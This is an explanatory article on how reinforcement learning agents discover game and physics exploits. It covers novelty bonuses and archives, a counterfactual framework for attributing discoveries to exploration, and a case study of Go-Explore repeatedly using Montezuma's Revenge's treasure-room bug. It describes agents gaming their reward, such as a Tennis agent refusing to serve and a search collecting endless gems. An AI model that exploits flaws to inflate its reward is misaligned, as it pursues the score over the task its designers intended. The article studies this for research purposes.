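# Game and physics exploits found by exploring reinforcement learning agents

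## What exploits are and how agents explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers often train agents in video games and physics simulators because a computer can run these faster than real time and repeat them millions of times. During training, some agents have found bugs and loopholes that the developers did not know about. An exploit is behaviour that gains reward, or breaks the environment, in a way the designers did not intend. An exploit's trigger is the sequence of states and actions that sets it off.

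### One game as an example

Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game for the Atari 2600 console, has served as a test for learning agents for more than a decade. According to Farama's *MontezumaRevenge*, a documentation page for a library of training environments, the goal is to reach a treasure through a maze of chambers while collecting valuables and tools and avoiding deadly creatures. The agent receives the screen as a 210 by 160 pixel image and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state of the game.

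An episode is one playthrough. It begins when the software resets the game and often ends when the player loses the last life (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*). The reward at each step is normally the change in the game's score, so the rewards of an episode add up to the final score. This reward is called extrinsic because it comes from the task. Training consists of playing many episodes and adjusting the policy to make actions that led to reward more likely.

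The learning algorithm works from the score and has no other information about the game's purpose. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal.

Not every surprise is an exploit. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent that took advantage of a key that reappears after enough time has passed. They hadn't known that the key reappears, but they describe this as a feature of the game, and its developers may well have intended it.

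### Where a flaw can lie

Several layers of software, written by different people, stand between an agent and its reward. For Atari games, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes the game code, an emulator and a layer that turns the game into a learning problem. Simulated robots also use a physics engine. The flaws in the next four paragraphs are invented unless a source is named.

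The game program is the original developers' code, typically 2 to 4 kilobytes on an Atari cartridge. Suppose the program removes a coin when the player touches it, but not if the player leaves the room in the same frame. A player with good timing can then collect the same coin repeatedly.

An emulator imitates a game console's hardware so that old games run on a modern computer. The Arcade Learning Environment uses the open-source emulator Stella, and can save a game's complete state and restore it later. If an emulator left one timer out of the saved state, a bomb that was about to explode might never go off after a restore. The game's code would be correct, and a player on the original console could not reproduce the effect.

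A physics engine simulates motion and collisions in small time steps. If it checks for collisions a hundred times a second, a fast enough ball can be in front of a thin wall at one check and behind it at the next, which lets it score a goal through the wall.

The last layer consists of the reward and action rules that the researchers added. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) notes that someone has to locate each game's score in memory and identify the conditions that end an episode. Suppose that researchers reward every increase in the number of keys the player holds, in a game that lets the player put keys down. The agent can collect rewards for the whole episode by repeatedly dropping and picking up one key, without any malfunction in the game. In a milder, real example, Bellemare and colleagues limited the length of episodes partly because an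 agent in Tennis could play forever by refusing to serve. In their benchmark, a policy that pressed nothing, and so needed no exploration, did best in Tennis and two other games because it lost no points.

The rules for how actions are chosen and carried out also affect which exploits an agent can trigger. Most Atari agents choose an action only every fourth or fifth frame, and the software repeats it in between. The emulated games are also deterministic, so a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. To discourage agents from memorising such sequences, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one during testing. When Salimans and Chen tested their agent with a 25% chance of repetition at every frame, its score fell from 74,500 to about 10,000. Sticky actions could also disrupt an exploit that depends on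 exact timing.

### Exploration by chance

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest learns nothing about the alternatives, so agents have to explore. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces the usual division of exploration methods into undirected and directed to Thrun's *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Undirected methods vary actions or parameters at random and keep no record of what is new.

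The simplest form of undirected exploration picks every action at random. A common refinement, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. With ε = 0.05 and 18 actions, an agent has a 1 in 360 chance of making any particular move other than its preferred one. The chance of making three specific moves of this kind in a row is about 1 in 47 million. Amin and colleagues note that, over infinite time, ε-greedy visits every pair of state and action infinitely often. In practice, whether undirected exploration reaches a trigger depends on the search budget, the number of frames or episodes an experiment can run.

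Other agents explore by sampling actions from their policy. The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Many algorithms add a small term to the training objective that favours high entropy, which keeps the policy from settling on particular actions too early. This term resembles an exploration bonus, but it depends only on the action probabilities and not on how often the agent has visited a state, so the exploration remains undirected.

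Agents can also explore by varying the parameters of the policy instead of its actions. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of NoisyNet, which adds noise to the weights of the neural network. Evolutionary methods try populations of policies with slightly different weights. A single change to the weights can alter behaviour throughout an episode, which a single random action seldom does.

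All these methods work poorly when rewards are sparse. The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is for collecting a key. To reach it, the agent has to climb down a ladder and a rope, descend a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The probability of completing the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each stage, and Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They also analyse a toy problem in which the agent must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row, or start over. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward, or about a million for N = 20 and a trillion for N = 40.

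Ordinary algorithms can fail to explore well even with a lot of computing power. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that such algorithms scored 2,500 points or fewer in Montezuma's Revenge, even with up to 22 billion frames of experience. In Pitfall, another Atari game, 32 positive rewards are scattered over 255 rooms and many actions lose the player a few points, so the same algorithms learned to do effectively nothing. Novelty bonuses are older than these benchmarks. Amin and colleagues describe a curiosity reward that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Sparse rewards in games like these later led researchers to adapt such bonuses to large games, and led Ecoffet and colleagues to build Go-Explore around an archive.

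### Novelty bonuses

Directed exploration is search steered towards rarely visited states. *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, by Thrun and Moller, describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot had to cross a room with two equally good paths around one obstacle. With random exploration, the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the resulting controller found neither path. A robot that mostly exploited what it had already learned found one path and crashed 11,000 times in 15,000 runs. A robot steered towards regions where its model of the room was likely to be inaccurate found both paths, with 4,000 crashes in 15,000 runs. The room was very simple, but the experiment illustrates how an agent that keeps using one good solution can miss another.

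Deep reinforcement learning usually achieves such steering with a novelty bonus, extra reward that the learning algorithm gives for unfamiliar states. Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the reward for a step as r = e + i, where e is the extrinsic reward and i is the bonus, also called intrinsic reward. In the count-based form, n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and

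r = e + 1/√n(s).

The table gives the result for a step that leaves the score unchanged (e = 0) and for a step that earns one point (e = 1).

| Visits n(s) | Bonus | r when e = 0 | r when e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The first visit to a state earns a bonus of one point, and by the ten-thousandth visit the bonus is negligible. An agent that spends 10,000 steps in a single state earns just under 200 points in bonuses, while one that visits a new state at each of 10,000 steps earns 10,000. With the bonus, the agent can earn reward all along the way to the first key, as well as for reaching it.

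Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain the square root in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. Uncertainty about a state's rewards and consequences shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that state, and earlier theoretical work used this to derive the bonus. In practice researchers scale the bonus down, and in this paper they multiply it by 0.05.

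Counting visits to each screen fails in large games because an agent rarely meets exactly the same screen twice, so almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A statistical model assigns the current screen a probability ρ, learns from that screen once, and then assigns it a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.019, the screen was nearly new to the model and the pseudo-count is about 1. If it rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. Seeing one screen can also raise the pseudo-counts of similar screens, which doesn't happen with plain counting.

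With this bonus, the agent learned within 50 million frames to navigate 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. The same agent trained without the bonus progressed much more slowly, so the learning algorithm alone does not explain the gain in that game. Later bonuses measure novelty in other ways. Random network distillation (RND), for example, uses the error in predicting a fixed random network's output.

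Bonuses also differ in how long they last. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has ever experienced, from episodic ones, which reset every episode. An agent can therefore get an episodic bonus for reaching the same strange corner of a game in each new episode, whereas a global bonus for it wears off.

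An exploration bonus changes what the agent is rewarded for while it lasts. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the final policy away from the best solution, and describes a scaling factor that can shrink the bonus over time. A novelty bonus, for example, may strongly attract an agent to a glitch that fills the screen with unfamiliar patterns, even if the glitch adds nothing to the score and so gives an ordinary agent no reason to repeat it.

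### Archives

An archive is a collection of distinct states or behaviours from which search restarts. A basic archive-based algorithm picks a stored state, returns to it, acts at random for a while, and adds any sufficiently new state to the archive. Go-Explore, the best-known algorithm of this kind in games, groups similar states into cells so that the archive does not fill up with near-identical screens.

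Restarting partway through a long action sequence can greatly reduce the number of steps an agent needs to learn it. In Salimans and Chen's toy problem, an agent that starts next to the reward and then from points progressively further back needs on the order of N² steps, or about 400 instead of a million for N = 20. Their starting points came from a human demonstration. An agent that uses an archive has to find its own, so it may save fewer steps, but it still no longer has to repeat the whole sequence by luck before trying something new at the end.

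The two approaches can also be combined. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run copies of a game in parallel and replace each copy that fails with a clone of the one with the highest reward, using novelty to break ties. They report finding high-reward trajectories in about a tenth of the game steps that agents trained with bonuses needed. The method depends on resetting the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical robot. Training with a bonus remains the dominant approach.

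### Did exploration produce the exploits?

Directed exploration still depends on chance. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that agents with a novelty bonus rely on random variation to discover new states and on the bonus to return to them. The copies in Mhammedi and Cohan's search also act at random between resets. A bonus or an archive mainly determines where the random actions happen.

This makes it harder to attribute an exploit to directed exploration. Ordinary training may well find an exploit if the trigger is short, lies near a route that the score already rewards, and raises the score immediately. Directed search is a much more likely explanation when the trigger is long and brings no reward along the way, though competition between agents can also push them into unfamiliar situations. The question for each documented case is whether ordinary training would also have found the exploit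 within a realistic search budget. Directed exploration may have been necessary, may only have sped up the discovery, may have provided the incentive for it, or may have played no part.

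## How to judge whether exploration caused a discovery

An agent can trigger a bug once in a billion frames and never do it again. By the time an exploit appears in a paper, the agent has usually reached the trigger, the algorithm has kept some trace of it, and the agent has repeated the exploit often enough for a person to notice. Directed exploration can help with any of these three steps, so its effect on each is worth assessing separately.

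### Reaching, keeping and repeating

Reaching a trigger means performing it for the first time. In a racing game, for example, a car might jump half a lap ahead when it reverses into a particular barrier at full speed. An agent that never reverses will not reach this trigger, however long it trains. A novelty bonus may help, because reversing gives the agent views of the track that it has seldom seen.

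An agent keeps a discovery if the first success has a lasting effect. An archive stores the new state. Without an archive, the success has to change the policy's weights, and one lucky episode among millions may change them too little to matter. Training can also settle on another behavior too early. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a test in which the agent's first action sends it into one of two long chains. At every level, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end, and high rewards are found only at the far ends. One agent reached the end of a chain, but its policy quickly became deterministic and it stopped exploring the other chain, which had the larger reward.

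Repeating means the agent performs the trigger again because doing so increases its reward. That reward can be a higher score, as when the agent jumps half a lap ahead, or a novelty bonus, as when a glitch only shows it something unfamiliar.

Different parts of a system can be responsible for different steps in a discovery. For example, Go-Explore found a treasure room bug in Montezuma's Revenge. The archive could help the agent reach the bug and retain it, while the game's score rewarded repeating it.

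### The possible verdicts

Each verdict describes what would have happened if the same agent had trained on the same budget without directed exploration.

| Verdict | Expected result without directed exploration |
|---|---|
| Necessary within the budget | The agent probably misses the exploit |
| Hastened the discovery | The agent probably finds the exploit, but later |
| Supplied the motive | The agent may perform the trigger, but nothing rewards it for doing so again |
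| Played no part | The agent finds the exploit about as soon |
| Cannot tell | The available evidence fits more than one of the above |

"Probably" means a chance of more than one half. That cutoff is a convention, and an estimate of the chance describes a case close to it better. "Played no part" also covers agents that had no novelty bonus or archive, such as those that discovered box surfing in a game of hide-and-seek, if nothing else steered them towards rarely visited states. An exploit that earns no reward except the novelty bonus may also be hard to reach. The bonus then both gave the agent an incentive to use the exploit and made the discovery possible.

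### Why the budget matters

Suppose that an agent has the same chance p of performing the trigger in every episode, independently of all the others. It misses in one episode with probability 1 − p, and in all of B episodes with probability (1 − p)^B. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^B,

and the average wait for the first success is 1/p episodes. With a budget of 100 million episodes (B = 10^8), an agent has about a 10% chance of finding a trigger with p = 10^-9. It is almost certain to find one with p = 10^-6.

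Now suppose p is 10^-9 for ordinary training and directed exploration raises it to 10^-6. The last column of the table gives the excess fraction, a measure from epidemiology. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines it as the probability of disease by a certain age minus the probability without the risk factor, with the difference divided by the first probability. Here the budget replaces age, and directed exploration replaces the risk factor.

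| Budget in episodes | Chance with ordinary training | Chance with directed exploration | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| 10^8 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 90.5% |
| 10^9 | 63% | almost 100% | 37% |
| 10^10 | 99.995% | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

The game and the agents are the same in every row, but the verdict changes from "necessary" to "hastened" between 10^8 and 10^9 episodes. A claim that exploration was necessary is therefore incomplete unless it states the episode budget.

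In the bottom row the excess fraction is close to zero, even though directed exploration still cuts the average wait from a billion episodes to a million. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with exposures that make a disease occur earlier. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure, from the wider group of etiologic cases, in which the exposure was needed for the disease to occur when it did. *Causal models in epidemiology* warns that the usual formulas generally underestimate the etiologic cases, because they can't account for cases that would have occurred later anyway. A comparison of two agents should therefore report both how often each found the exploit and how long it took.

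According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat an exposure as a cause if, without it, the outcome would have happened later or not at all.

Philosophers disagree about whether an event that only hastens or delays another is a cause of it. On the simplest counterfactual theory, one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, imagines a forest that lightning sets on fire in June and that would have burned in May if it had not rained heavily in April. People would not say that the rain caused the fire, although they readily accept as causes events that only made something burn sooner. David Lewis rejects this asymmetry in *Causation as Influence* (2000) and notes that Bennett later abandoned it too. For Lewis, an event that changes when or how another happens can be a cause of it, whether it hastens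 or delays it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports the objection that this yields far too many causes. If a full stomach slows a poison, for example, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of his death. *Hasteners and delayers* (2018) proposes that we call something a cause only if, without it, the effect could more easily have failed to occur, which typically holds for hasteners and not for delayers. All of these views can count exploration that hastens a discovery as one of its causes. But "caused" covers both exploration that saved ten minutes of computing and exploration that saved ten thousand years, so it is more informative to say whether exploration hastened the discovery or was necessary for it.

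### A 20-step chain

The value of p can easily be very small when a trigger takes many steps. In a 20-step version of Salimans and Chen's toy problem, each step offers two actions, the wrong one ends the attempt, and only the last step earns a reward. Random play needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 attempts on average to earn it.

Compare this with a simple archive, which at first contains only the starting state. For each attempt, the algorithm picks one of the stored cells with equal probability, restores the game to that point and takes one random action. It makes progress only if it picks the furthest cell and then takes the right action. With k cells in the archive, the probability of this is 1/k × 1/2, so the next new cell takes 2k attempts on average. The total for all 20 steps is

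2(1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420.

For a chain of N steps the archive needs N(N + 1) attempts and random play needs 2^N.

| Steps in the trigger | Random play | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 110 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 420 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,640 |

When the trigger is only four steps long, searching with the archive is slightly slower, because it wastes attempts on cells near the start. So if an agent with an archive finds a four-step exploit near the beginning of a game, the archive probably contributed little to the discovery.

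The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Restoring the game is exact and free.** If the agent instead has to replay its earlier actions from the start, the 420 attempts take 3,080 actions on average. Random play takes about 2.1 million, so the gap remains large. Replaying also requires a deterministic game, and sticky actions could throw it off course.
- **The archive contains nothing else.** A real game has many other places to explore. If the archive also holds 10,000 cells that lead nowhere near the trigger, the average rises from 420 to 400,420 attempts, which is only about 2.6 times better than random play. Practical algorithms therefore need a way to favour promising cells.
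- **Every step gets its own cell.** Suppose that the algorithm treats four consecutive steps as one cell and keeps only the first state it found there. A single action never leads out of that cell, so the search gets stuck. Longer bursts of random actions would solve this, but they would need four right actions in a row.
- **Neither method learns from its mistakes.** An agent that remembered which action had failed at each step would need far fewer than 420 attempts.

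*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls this kind of problem a combination lock. It notes that any algorithm that doesn't adapt its exploration to what it has seen does about as badly as random play. Algorithms that add suitable bonuses for rarely tried actions have guarantees that grow only polynomially with the numbers of steps, states and actions. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses the same chain and argues that it is very representative of sparse-reward problems such as Montezuma's Revenge.

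### Deep exploration

A bonus doesn't help if the agent considers only the next step. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a diver who starts in the top left corner of an N by N grid and sinks one row per step while moving left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The diver reaches the chest only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The diver doesn't know in advance which of the two actions means "right" in a given cell.

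An agent that maximises its expected reward never opens the chest, because treasure and bomb are equally likely and the trip reduces its reward. An agent that values information, but only information from its next action, also gives up. Once it knows which action moves it right from the first cell, repeating that action slightly reduces its reward and teaches it nothing immediately. An agent that assumes there is treasure until it learns otherwise finds out what the chest holds within N episodes. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, because the agent accepts several unrewarding steps for what it may learn afterwards. An agent that chooses actions at random takes about 2^N episodes, or roughly a quadrillion for N = 50.

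Ordinary training can do even worse than random play here. Once an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 has learned to avoid the small penalty for moving right, it moves right with a probability of only 0.025 at each step. For N = 20, its chance of reaching the chest in one episode is about 10^-32, compared with about one in a million for random play. Because training changes p, the formula with a constant p fails. The chance of discovery is instead 1 minus the product of (1 − p_i) over all episodes i, where p_i is the chance in episode i. Ordinary training may therefore have almost no chance of finding an exploit whose approach loses points, even if a random player would find it.

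Rewards along the way can make a long trigger easier to learn. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives an example in which every right action earns 1 point, so an agent need only follow the immediate rewards. It estimates that this takes T²A samples for T steps and A actions, or 800 for 20 steps with two actions. Such a trigger is as long as the one in the combination lock, but ordinary training can learn it one step at a time. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) cites earlier work on conditions under which purely random exploration needs only polynomially many samples, and warns that distracting rewards can mislead ε-greedy agents.

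The length of the action sequence that triggers an exploit is weak evidence that exploration caused the discovery unless we also know how the score changes during the sequence. Penalties along the way are stronger evidence of directed exploration than a lack of rewards.

### What evidence would settle a case

The most useful experiment is to train the same agent in the same environment for the same number of frames, with the novelty bonus set to zero. For an agent that explores by returning to an archive of stored states, the equivalent is to start every attempt from the beginning of the game. The frames spent returning to stored states should count towards the agent's total, or the comparison favours the archive.

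Testing whether an exploration bonus made a difference requires keeping everything else the same, including the learning algorithm. When Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts, they compared agents with and without a count-based bonus on 60 Atari games. After 200 million frames per game, the agent with the bonus did better overall. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) used a different learning algorithm, Rainbow, and varied only the bonus. It found no significant improvement from recent bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge or other games that are hard to explore. In easier games, the bonuses sometimes did worse than ε-greedy. Removing a bonus therefore shows what it contributed to one agent, and the result may not carry over to another.

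Both versions of the agent, with and without the exploration bonus, need many runs with different seeds, the numbers that initialise a program's random choices. For example, three of ten runs with the bonus might find an exploit, while none of ten runs without it do. If the bonus made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the bonus group about one time in ten. With five successes instead of three, this probability drops to 1.6%.

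Researchers should also log every occurrence of the trigger during training, since the final policy shows only what the agent learned to repeat. In the racing game, a few lines of code could record each time the car moves more than 50 metres in a single frame. If the agent without a bonus made the jump 40 times but never learned to repeat it, reaching the trigger was not the obstacle. Researchers need to know what to log, so after finding an unexpected exploit they have to add the check and repeat the runs. In trials with planted bugs, they know the triggers from the start.

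Another test is to start an ordinary agent just before the trigger, for example from a state saved three steps earlier. If the agent quickly learns the exploit, the score is enough to sustain it and the hard part was reaching that point. If it performs the trigger many times and still drops the behaviour, the score probably doesn't reward the exploit, and the original agent may have learned it because of a novelty bonus. A further check is to turn off the bonus for an agent that already uses the exploit and continue training. If only the bonus rewarded the behaviour, it should fade.

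These experiments test different things. An agent that learns an exploit when it starts beside the trigger might never reach the trigger in a normal game. Another agent might perform the trigger once in a normal game but never learn the exploit. Few published cases include all of these tests, so readers often have to judge from the length of the trigger, the rewards near it and the experiment's budget.

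### How judgments go wrong

Published exploits are a selected sample, because researchers have more reason to write about an agent that broke a game than about 500 runs in which nothing odd happened. Suppose a thousand projects train ordinary agents on the same game, each with a 1% chance of finding a certain bug. About ten will find it, and someone who reads only those ten reports may conclude that ordinary training finds the bug easily. Reports from projects that use novelty bonuses can mislead in the same way. Drug regulators face a similar problem with voluntarily reported side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against estimating frequencies from such reports. A collection of anecdotes can show that an exploit is possible for some kind of agent, but it is weak evidence of how likely that agent was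 to find it.

People also read too much into control runs in which agents find nothing. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For a control run, the corresponding questions are whether anyone logged the trigger and how many episodes the agents played.

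Even with perfect logging, a few runs leave a lot of room for doubt. If an event has probability π in each of n independent runs, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − π)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for π, which gives a 95% upper bound of

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 10 the bound is about 26%, so if ten control runs never find an exploit, ordinary training might still find it in about a quarter of runs. It takes 29 runs without a discovery to bring the bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

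The bound also applies only to the budget that the researchers tested. If each of the ten runs lasted 100 million episodes, a 26% chance per run corresponds to p of about 3 × 10^-9 per episode. If p stays constant, a single run ten times as long would have a 95% chance of finding the exploit. Ten control runs that all fail to find the exploit can therefore support the conclusion that directed exploration was necessary within 100 million episodes, but they don't rule out that it only sped up a discovery that undirected exploration would probably make within a billion.

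## Go-Explore and the treasure room bug in Montezuma's Revenge

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the player collects gems worth 1,000 points each until the game moves on to the next level. Go-Explore found a way to stay in this room indefinitely while gems kept appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues described the bug in 2019 and counted the runs whose best result depended on it. They did not repeat the search without an archive, so judging how much the archive contributed has to start from how the algorithm works.

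### Detachment and derailment

Researchers at Uber AI Labs designed Go-Explore to avoid two problems that they suspected in agents with novelty bonuses. One is detachment, which arises because a bonus shrinks as the agent collects it. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine an agent that starts every episode between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, then random actions lead it into the eastern maze, which also offers plenty of bonuses. By the time the agent has explored the whole eastern maze, its neural network may no longer produce the behaviour that led through the western one. The bonuses in the explored half of the western maze have also run out, so nothing guides the agent back to where it left off.

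Derailment happens when an agent tries to return to a promising place. An agent with a bonus returns by following its policy with some random variation, which can ruin a long route. If a route takes 300 exact actions and each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, the agent completes the route in only about 5% of attempts. With a 0.1% chance, it succeeds 74% of the time but tries something new only once in a thousand actions.

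Both problems began as hypotheses. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earns a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. An earlier version of the paper (2020) describes a control experiment in which an ordinary agent used the same cells as Go-Explore and received a bonus of 1/√n for entering a cell, where n is the number of episodes in which it had entered that cell. In 2 billion frames the control agent never earned the reward or learned to grasp the object reliably, while Go-Explore's search found a way to put the object on each of the four shelves within 20 million frames. The developers attribute the control agent's failure to derailment. However, Go-Explore could also restore saved states of the simulator, which the control agent could not, so the experiment is stronger evidence that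 an archive combined with restoring states helps than that derailment caused the failure.

### How the search works

Go-Explore first searches for a high-scoring sequence of actions without using a neural network, then trains a network to play. The search groups screens into cells. It converts each screen to greyscale, shrinks it to 11 by 8 blocks and rounds the brightness of each block to an integer from 0 to 8. Screens that produce the same small picture belong to the same cell. The algorithm keeps an archive of the cells it has found. The archive starts with one cell, containing the beginning of the game, and grows as the algorithm repeats four steps.

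**Choosing a cell.** The algorithm picks a cell at random, with a preference for those it has rarely chosen or seen. Leaving out some negligible constants, the weight of a cell in Ecoffet and colleagues' experiment on Montezuma's Revenge is

w = 1 + 0.1/√(c + 0.001) + 0.3/√(s + 0.001),

where c is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the cell and s is the number of times it has seen it. The probability of choosing a cell is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A cell that the search has seen once and never chosen has a weight of about 4.5. After one choice the weight falls to 1.4, and for a cell that the search has often chosen and seen it is close to 1. No cell ever drops out of the search entirely.

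To return to a cell, Go-Explore loads the emulator state that it saved with the cell. This avoids derailment, because no random action can interfere on the way. It also saves computation. The runs that solved level 1 took an average of 640 million game frames to do so, and would have taken about 33 billion if the algorithm had replayed each route from the start.

After returning to a cell, the agent explores from it by taking random actions for 100 training frames, each lasting four game frames. At each training frame, it has a 95% chance of repeating its previous action. Exploration ends early if the agent loses a life.

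For each new cell, the algorithm archives the route, its length, the score and the emulator state. If the agent later reaches that cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route and state replace the old ones. The replacement also resets c to zero, which raises the cell's weight by about 3.

The search produces a fixed list of button presses, which usually fails if anything in the game happens slightly earlier or later. Go-Explore therefore trains a policy with Salimans and Chen's method, which works backwards from the end of a successful route. Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions and up to 30 idle steps at the start of the game so the policy would learn to cope with noise. Training on a single route that solved level 1 succeeded in only 40% of attempts, but training on ten routes at once succeeded in all five attempts. The resulting policies averaged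 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts.

### What the developers found

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times, for 1.2 billion game frames each. It solved level 1 in 57 runs, and in 51 of these the highest-scoring route used the bug.

The 51 runs are those in which the bug gave the best score, and it may have occurred in others. In the other six of the 57 runs that solved level 1, the search could have triggered the bug and later found a higher score on another route. The figure also leaves out the 43 runs that did not solve level 1. A run that reached the treasure room but triggered the bug on every visit would never have entered level 2, so it would be counted among those 43.

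A human player had also found the bug. Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge*, a page about oddities in the console game, credits it to Enrique Rodriguez and calls it a curse. The player has to push against the right side of the treasure room, where the character came in, until the music stops. The character then doesn't fall through the floor as usual and can collect unlimited treasures, but can never leave the room. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the site, call the bug little known, and don't claim to have discovered it first. The Compendium mentions the Stella emulator only in connection with a different oddity, so the flaw is probably in the game's own code.

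The bug inflated the search's scores, so the developers filtered out the affected routes before training any policies. From each of the 57 runs, they discarded every route that had not reached the highest level in the archive. A route that enters level 2 can't have triggered the bug in level 1, because the bug makes it impossible to leave the room. This filter needs no description of the bug, but it works only in runs that have found a normal way out. Because it is applied after the search, it also doesn't recover the time the search spent collecting gems.

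In another version of the experiment, the developers defined cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the rooms where the character had found the keys it was holding. They also multiplied each cell's weight by 0.1 for every level it lay behind the furthest level reached. A cell in the treasure room of level 1 thus lost 90% of its weight once the search entered level 2, and 99% once it entered level 3. These runs spent less time on the bug, and none of their highest-scoring routes used it. Although the bug offered unlimited points, moving on earned more within the search budget. The runs solved nine levels on average and scored an average of 148,220 points, more than twice the 57,439 averaged by the runs with shrunken screens.

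By 2021 the average score of the search with shrunken screens had fallen to 24,758, according to Ecoffet and colleagues, even though it now ran for 2 billion frames. A new way of scoring may explain part of the drop, because *First return, then explore* counts only scores achieved at the end of an episode, and an agent stuck in the treasure room may never finish one. But the procedure for forming cells had also changed, and the paper notes that in games without negative rewards, the highest end-of-episode score is usually close to the highest in the whole archive.

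In the later work, Go-Explore's developers also ran into two bugs in the Arcade Learning Environment. One prevented scores above 1 million, and they patched it to compare their agents with the human record of 1.2 million. The other led them to end episodes of Montezuma's Revenge at the first lost life in one version of the algorithm. Both bugs lie outside the game, so fixing the learning environment can remove them.

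### How the search triggered the bug and kept it

Go-Explore reached the treasure room by using its archive to extend a route through many rooms, one short stretch at a time.

Inside the room, random actions had to trigger the bug. According to the human recipe, this means holding one direction for a while. Go-Explore's random actions are good at that because each has a 95% chance of being repeated, so the agent holds an action for about 1/0.05 = 20 training frames on average, or 1.3 seconds at 60 game frames per second. The Compendium doesn't give the length of the music, so the table shows the chance that a burst begins by holding "right" for various lengths of time, assuming the first action is equally likely to be any of the 18.

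| Length of hold | Training frames | Chance with 95% repetition | Chance with a new random action every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 seconds | 20 | 1 in 48 | about 10^-25 |
| 3.3 seconds | 50 | 1 in 220 | about 10^-63 |
| 6.7 seconds | 100 | 1 in 2,900 | about 10^-126 |

These figures are inferred from the published settings, since Ecoffet and colleagues don't report which actions triggered the bug. The chances are higher if diagonal moves to the right also trigger it. Even the lowest value in the third column is high for a search that makes millions of attempts. The developers had the agent repeat actions to help it move in a consistent direction, which also made this kind of trigger easy to find.

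The archive probably helped little during the hold. While the character pushes against a wall, the screen may not change enough to produce a new cell. The score stays the same and the route gets longer, so the algorithm would not replace the saved state with one from halfway through the hold. In that case, a single burst has to contain the whole hold.

Once the agent had triggered the bug, the replacement rule kept the resulting high-scoring states. Each gem adds 1,000 points, so when the agent collects one and moves around the room, it revisits known cells with a higher score than before, and the new states replace the saved ones. Each replacement also resets the count c, which raises the cell's weight from about 1 to more than 4. As long as gems keep appearing, the search is therefore more likely to return to the treasure room than to most other well-explored cells.

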